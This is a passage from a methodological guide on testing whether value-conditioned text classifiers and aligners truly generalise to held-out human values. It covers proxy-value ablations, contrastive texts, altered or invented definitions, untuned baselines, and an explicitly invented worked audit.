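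The main limitation is the small number of values. *Zero-Shot Hashing via Transferring Supervised Knowledge* (2016) reports that scores rose with similarity across ten image categories, but ten points give only a rough estimate of the slope. A correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about −0.19 to 0.86 across Schwartz's ten values, and about 0.06 to 0.78 across nineteen values.

### Removing the closest value

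A more direct test is to remove the suspected source of the borrowing. The researcher finds the retained value that is the best proxy for security, deletes its training sentences too, and retrains. If that value is conformity to rules, this removes about 2,800 training sentences from ValuesML. As when removing all of security's neighbours, the researcher also needs a control run that deletes about as many sentences from values that are poor proxies.

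Suppose the F1 for security is 0.30 for the untuned model, 0.40 after the first training run, 0.31 after training without conformity, and 0.38 in the control run. Conformity then accounts for about 0.07 (0.38 − 0.31) of the 0.10 that the first training run added.

*A Unified approach for Conventional Zero-shot, Generalized Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning* (2017) describes a similar comparison for images. The researchers trained on one third of the available classes, choosing either those nearest the unseen classes, those farthest from them, a middle group or a random group. The nearest classes were the most useful. The groups were the same size, so the difference must come from which classes they contained.

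A small drop is weaker evidence than a large one. With conformity removed, the model may rely on what it learned from tradition, the next-closest value, so the researcher should remove that too and repeat the test. After a large drop, the original score still supports a narrower claim, which covers only new values that have a close relative in training.

### Texts that separate two values

Borrowing works only when the two values occur together. The researcher can therefore test the model on texts that contain one value without the other, keeping the topic the same so that the model can't use it as a clue. These invented sentences are all about a border crossing.

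| | Conformity to rules | No conformity to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "Travellers who dodge the checks break the law and put everyone in danger." | "Guards should skip the paperwork if it helps them catch a smuggler in time." |
| No security | "Fill in the customs form, even for a box of chocolates, because the law requires it." | "The old customs house would make a wonderful dance hall." |

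The useful figure is the share of security-only texts that the model flags as security minus the share of conformity-only texts that it flags as security. This difference is clearly positive if the model recognises security and negative if it relies on what it learned about conformity. Many ValuesML sentences have only one of the two labels, but annotators who choose one value often leave out the other even when it applies, so someone should check both labels before using these sentences.

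The test for an aligner uses dilemmas in place of the texts. For example, a tenant who fears burglars wants to fit a second lock, but the lease forbids it. A model that has only learned to favour conformity will recommend obeying the lease, even when prompted to put security first.

A small change of wording can be enough to change a text's category. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from political event coding, where researchers label what one party does to another. Three descriptions of a hunger strike can involve the same people and share most of their words but get different labels. The label is "threaten" if a man announces the strike, "protest" if he stages it, and "yield" if he ends it after negotiations.

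Models often match words instead of applying a definition, because matching is easier. Halterman and Keith (2024) found in *Codebook LLMs* that Mistral-7B, a small language model, labelled a news story "rally" because the word appeared in its first sentence, although the story fitted the definition of a demonstration. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such shortcuts, also covers those that depend on comparing two inputs. A value-conditioned classifier could learn a shortcut of this kind, such as counting the words a text shares with the definition. So the security texts should avoid the definition's words, and some of the other texts should contain them.

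Shuffling the words of each text is an easier check. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, tried this on the entailment models that Yin and colleagues had released. On news topics, the models gave the same answer for 85% to 91% of the texts after shuffling, and accuracy rose slightly. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a person could also recognise a sports story from its words in any order. On film reviews, where the task was to tell praise from criticism, shuffling lowered the accuracy of two of the three models by 6 and 10 percentage points. The third model's accuracy didn't fall, but it had been barely better than guessing before the shuffle.

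Whether a sentence about borders expresses security or conformity depends on what it argues. If a model's security scores on the separating texts stay about the same after the words are shuffled, the model is probably reacting to vocabulary rather than the argument.

### Altered definitions

*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that language models can produce plausible labels from little more than a category's name. Researchers can check whether a model also uses the definition by changing the definition and rerunning the test, without retraining the model.

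Blanking the definition is the simplest alteration. If the score stays the same, the definition added nothing. A lower score is harder to interpret because it may exaggerate how much the model relies on the definition. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested three models as guardrails, which check conversations against a list of rules. When the researchers deleted all the rules, every model's F1 fell below 0.06 because the models defaulted to "safe". When they deleted only the rule that a conversation broke, which made "safe" the right answer, Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its answer in 64% of cases, but DynaGuard-8B, which was trained for this task, did so in only 36%.

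Swapping the definitions of labels tests whether a model follows a label's name or its definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on three collections of political texts, where "rally", for example, might appear with the definition of another kind of event. Mistral-7B gave the label that fitted the new definition in 3% to 13% of cases and the original label in 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers fitted neither. In a smaller test of 200 texts per collection, Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, followed the new definitions in about a quarter of cases on two of the collections and never on the third.

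Their fine-tuning results matter more for held-out values. They tested two models before and after fine-tuning on each collection. In all six comparisons, fine-tuning made the models more likely to give the original label, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but changed how often they followed the new definitions by at most 4 points. A model can therefore get better at a task without getting better at using definitions. The effect might be weaker for a held-out value, because fine-tuning includes no examples that tie its name to a meaning. But a model trained on retained values with fixed definitions has little need to use those definitions.

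Reversing the definition, so that a text counts as "security" if it welcomes danger, may be too crude a test. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 declined to answer when given plainly wrong definitions for an entailment task. With slightly wrong definitions, it scored exactly as well as with the correct ones, which suggests that it did not use the details.

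A narrower definition avoids both problems. The researcher could limit security to protection from natural disasters and exclude crime. The answer for the smuggling sentence should then change from "yes" to "no", while the answer for a sentence about flood defences should stay "yes". There is good evidence that models can adjust in this way. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave models definitions of toxic speech from other datasets. Narrow definitions lowered the share of texts that the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definition raised it by 13. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so it can't be used to tell whether a model has the right definition.

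In their results, one of the wrong definitions gave 82.6% accuracy and the right one gave 82.0%, so the researcher should look at which answers change and not only at the total score.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs two policies that require different decisions about the same image and gives a model credit only if it is right under both. This scoring rule also suits tests on values. If two value definitions require different answers about the same item, a model that ignores the definition gets one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50% but its score on pairs is 0%.

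When He and colleagues reversed the order of the categories in a prompt, without altering any definition, 21% of the answers changed. A researcher should measure this rate too, because a new definition that changes 25% of the answers has had little effect if reordering alone changes 21%.

### Renamed and invented values

A researcher can test how much a model relies on the word "security" by replacing it with a nonsense word, such as "dorvel", throughout the prompt and keeping the definition. He et al. ran a similar test with neutral labels, but their instructions and some definitions still contained the old names, and they caution that the results don't isolate the effect of familiar names.

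Halterman and Keith found that two small language models did worse with labels such as "LABEL_1" than with the real label names. How much a model relies on names seems to depend on its size. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models lost more accuracy than large ones when the labels in their examples were unrelated to the task. A result from one model may therefore not hold for another.

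Training can reduce a model's reliance on label names. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. The models were then much better at following examples with reversed labels, though they had not been trained on any. A researcher could similarly keep giving the retained values new nonsense names during training, so that only the definitions are useful.

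Renaming a value doesn't remove what the model learned about it in pretraining, so the model can still recognise security from a phrase like "safety and stability of society". Casanova and colleagues found signs that such prior concepts matter. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes a text toxic and compared the explanations with the definitions in six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (correlation 0.41).

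Inventing a value is the closest researchers can get to testing a model on one it did not meet in pretraining. Suppose "tarrow" means leaving part of a task unfinished so that later people can complete it. The sentence "Leave the north wall bare, so that whoever lives here in fifty years has something to paint" expresses tarrow. The researcher trains the model on Schwartz's values, gives it the definition of tarrow and tests it on a few hundred texts that people have written and labelled for the purpose.

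The weakness of this test is that tarrow consists of familiar concepts, such as restraint and concern for later generations. A model could score well by flagging every text about the future. Near misses make this harder:

- "The wall is bare because the painters went home early." The task is unfinished, but not for anyone's benefit.
- "We must finish the dyke now, or our grandchildren will drown." The speaker cares about later people but wants the task finished.

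A model that relies on only one of the two concepts gets one of these sentences wrong. But a model can also learn to combine concepts in pretraining, and any definition has to use words the model knows. Using an invented value therefore rules out memorised labels and descriptions of the value as explanations for a good score, but not general knowledge, so the comparison with the untuned model is still necessary.

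Invented categories can be much harder than familiar ones. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on 1,000 conversations, each with a list of safety rules. They then rewrote the rules with entirely fictional concepts but kept the rules' underlying structure. GPT-5.5, the best of fifteen systems, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 35.3% of cases before the rewriting and 12.9% after.

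The drop looks so large partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The lists average about 21 rules, so if mistakes on different rules were independent, accuracy per rule would have fallen only from about 95% to about 90%. Part of that fall may come from having to learn a whole set of new terms at once. Testing a single invented value would be easier, so the drop should be smaller.

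### The untuned model

Comparison with an untuned model overturned some early claims for entailment models. Ma and colleagues tested BERT before any training on entailment. It assigned 50.6% of questions to the right topic, while Yin and colleagues' three entailment models got between 37.9% and 43.8% right. On emotions, which are probably more like values, BERT had an F1 of 0.17 and the entailment models ranged from 0.13 to 0.25. Training on entailment may therefore help a model recognize what a text expresses, but all these scores are poor. The models are also old and small, so the comparison method is more useful today than the scores.

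One training run isn't enough for this comparison. Ma and colleagues trained five models with entailment accuracies between 90.0% and 90.8%, but the models' accuracies on the topic questions ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%.

Fine-tuning on retained values also teaches a model the required answer format and how often "yes" tends to be right, which can raise its score above the untuned model's. To separate this effect from learning about values, the researcher can fine-tune another copy on the same kind of question about topics, such as "Is this text about sport?". If that copy improves just as much on security, training on values gave no additional benefit. For an aligner, the correction for general shifts serves the same purpose.

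### A worked audit

This example and its numbers are invented. A team trains a value-conditioned classifier on all of Schwartz's values except security, then tests it on 1,000 sentences, half of which express security. The classifier gets 70% right, and a model trained on every value gets 80%. Because 70 / 80 is 0.875, the team claims that the classifier keeps 88% of its performance on a value it has never seen.

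An auditor adds two accuracy scores: 64% for the untuned model, and 66% for the best proxy, which is the classifier's own score for conformity to rules. For each starting point, the table shows how much of the improvement from full training remains when security is held out.

| Starting point | Gain with security held out | Gain with full training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70 points | 80 points | 88% |
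| Guessing (50%) | 20 points | 30 points | 67% |
| Untuned model (64%) | 6 points | 16 points | 38% |
| Best proxy (66%) | 4 points | 14 points | 29% |

The untuned model and the proxy may be right about different sentences, so the auditor also averages their scores for each sentence. This combination uses only pretraining and conformity, yet it gets 68% right, 2 points below the classifier. If the combination and the classifier give different answers on 15% of the sentences, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 points, so the classifier's remaining advantage could be chance.

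Retraining gives a similar result. The classifier scores 67% when retrained without conformity and 69% when retrained without an unrelated value of the same size, so conformity accounts for about 2 of the 6 points that training added.

One control supports the team's result. When the made-up name "dorvel" replaces "security", the classifier scores 66% and the untuned model 61%. Training still adds 5 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the familiar name.

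The team can still claim that training on other values improved its classifier's accuracy on security by about 6 points. But it should add that about a third of the improvement probably came from one of those values, conformity to rules, and that a larger test would be needed to show whether pretraining and conformity together can explain the rest.
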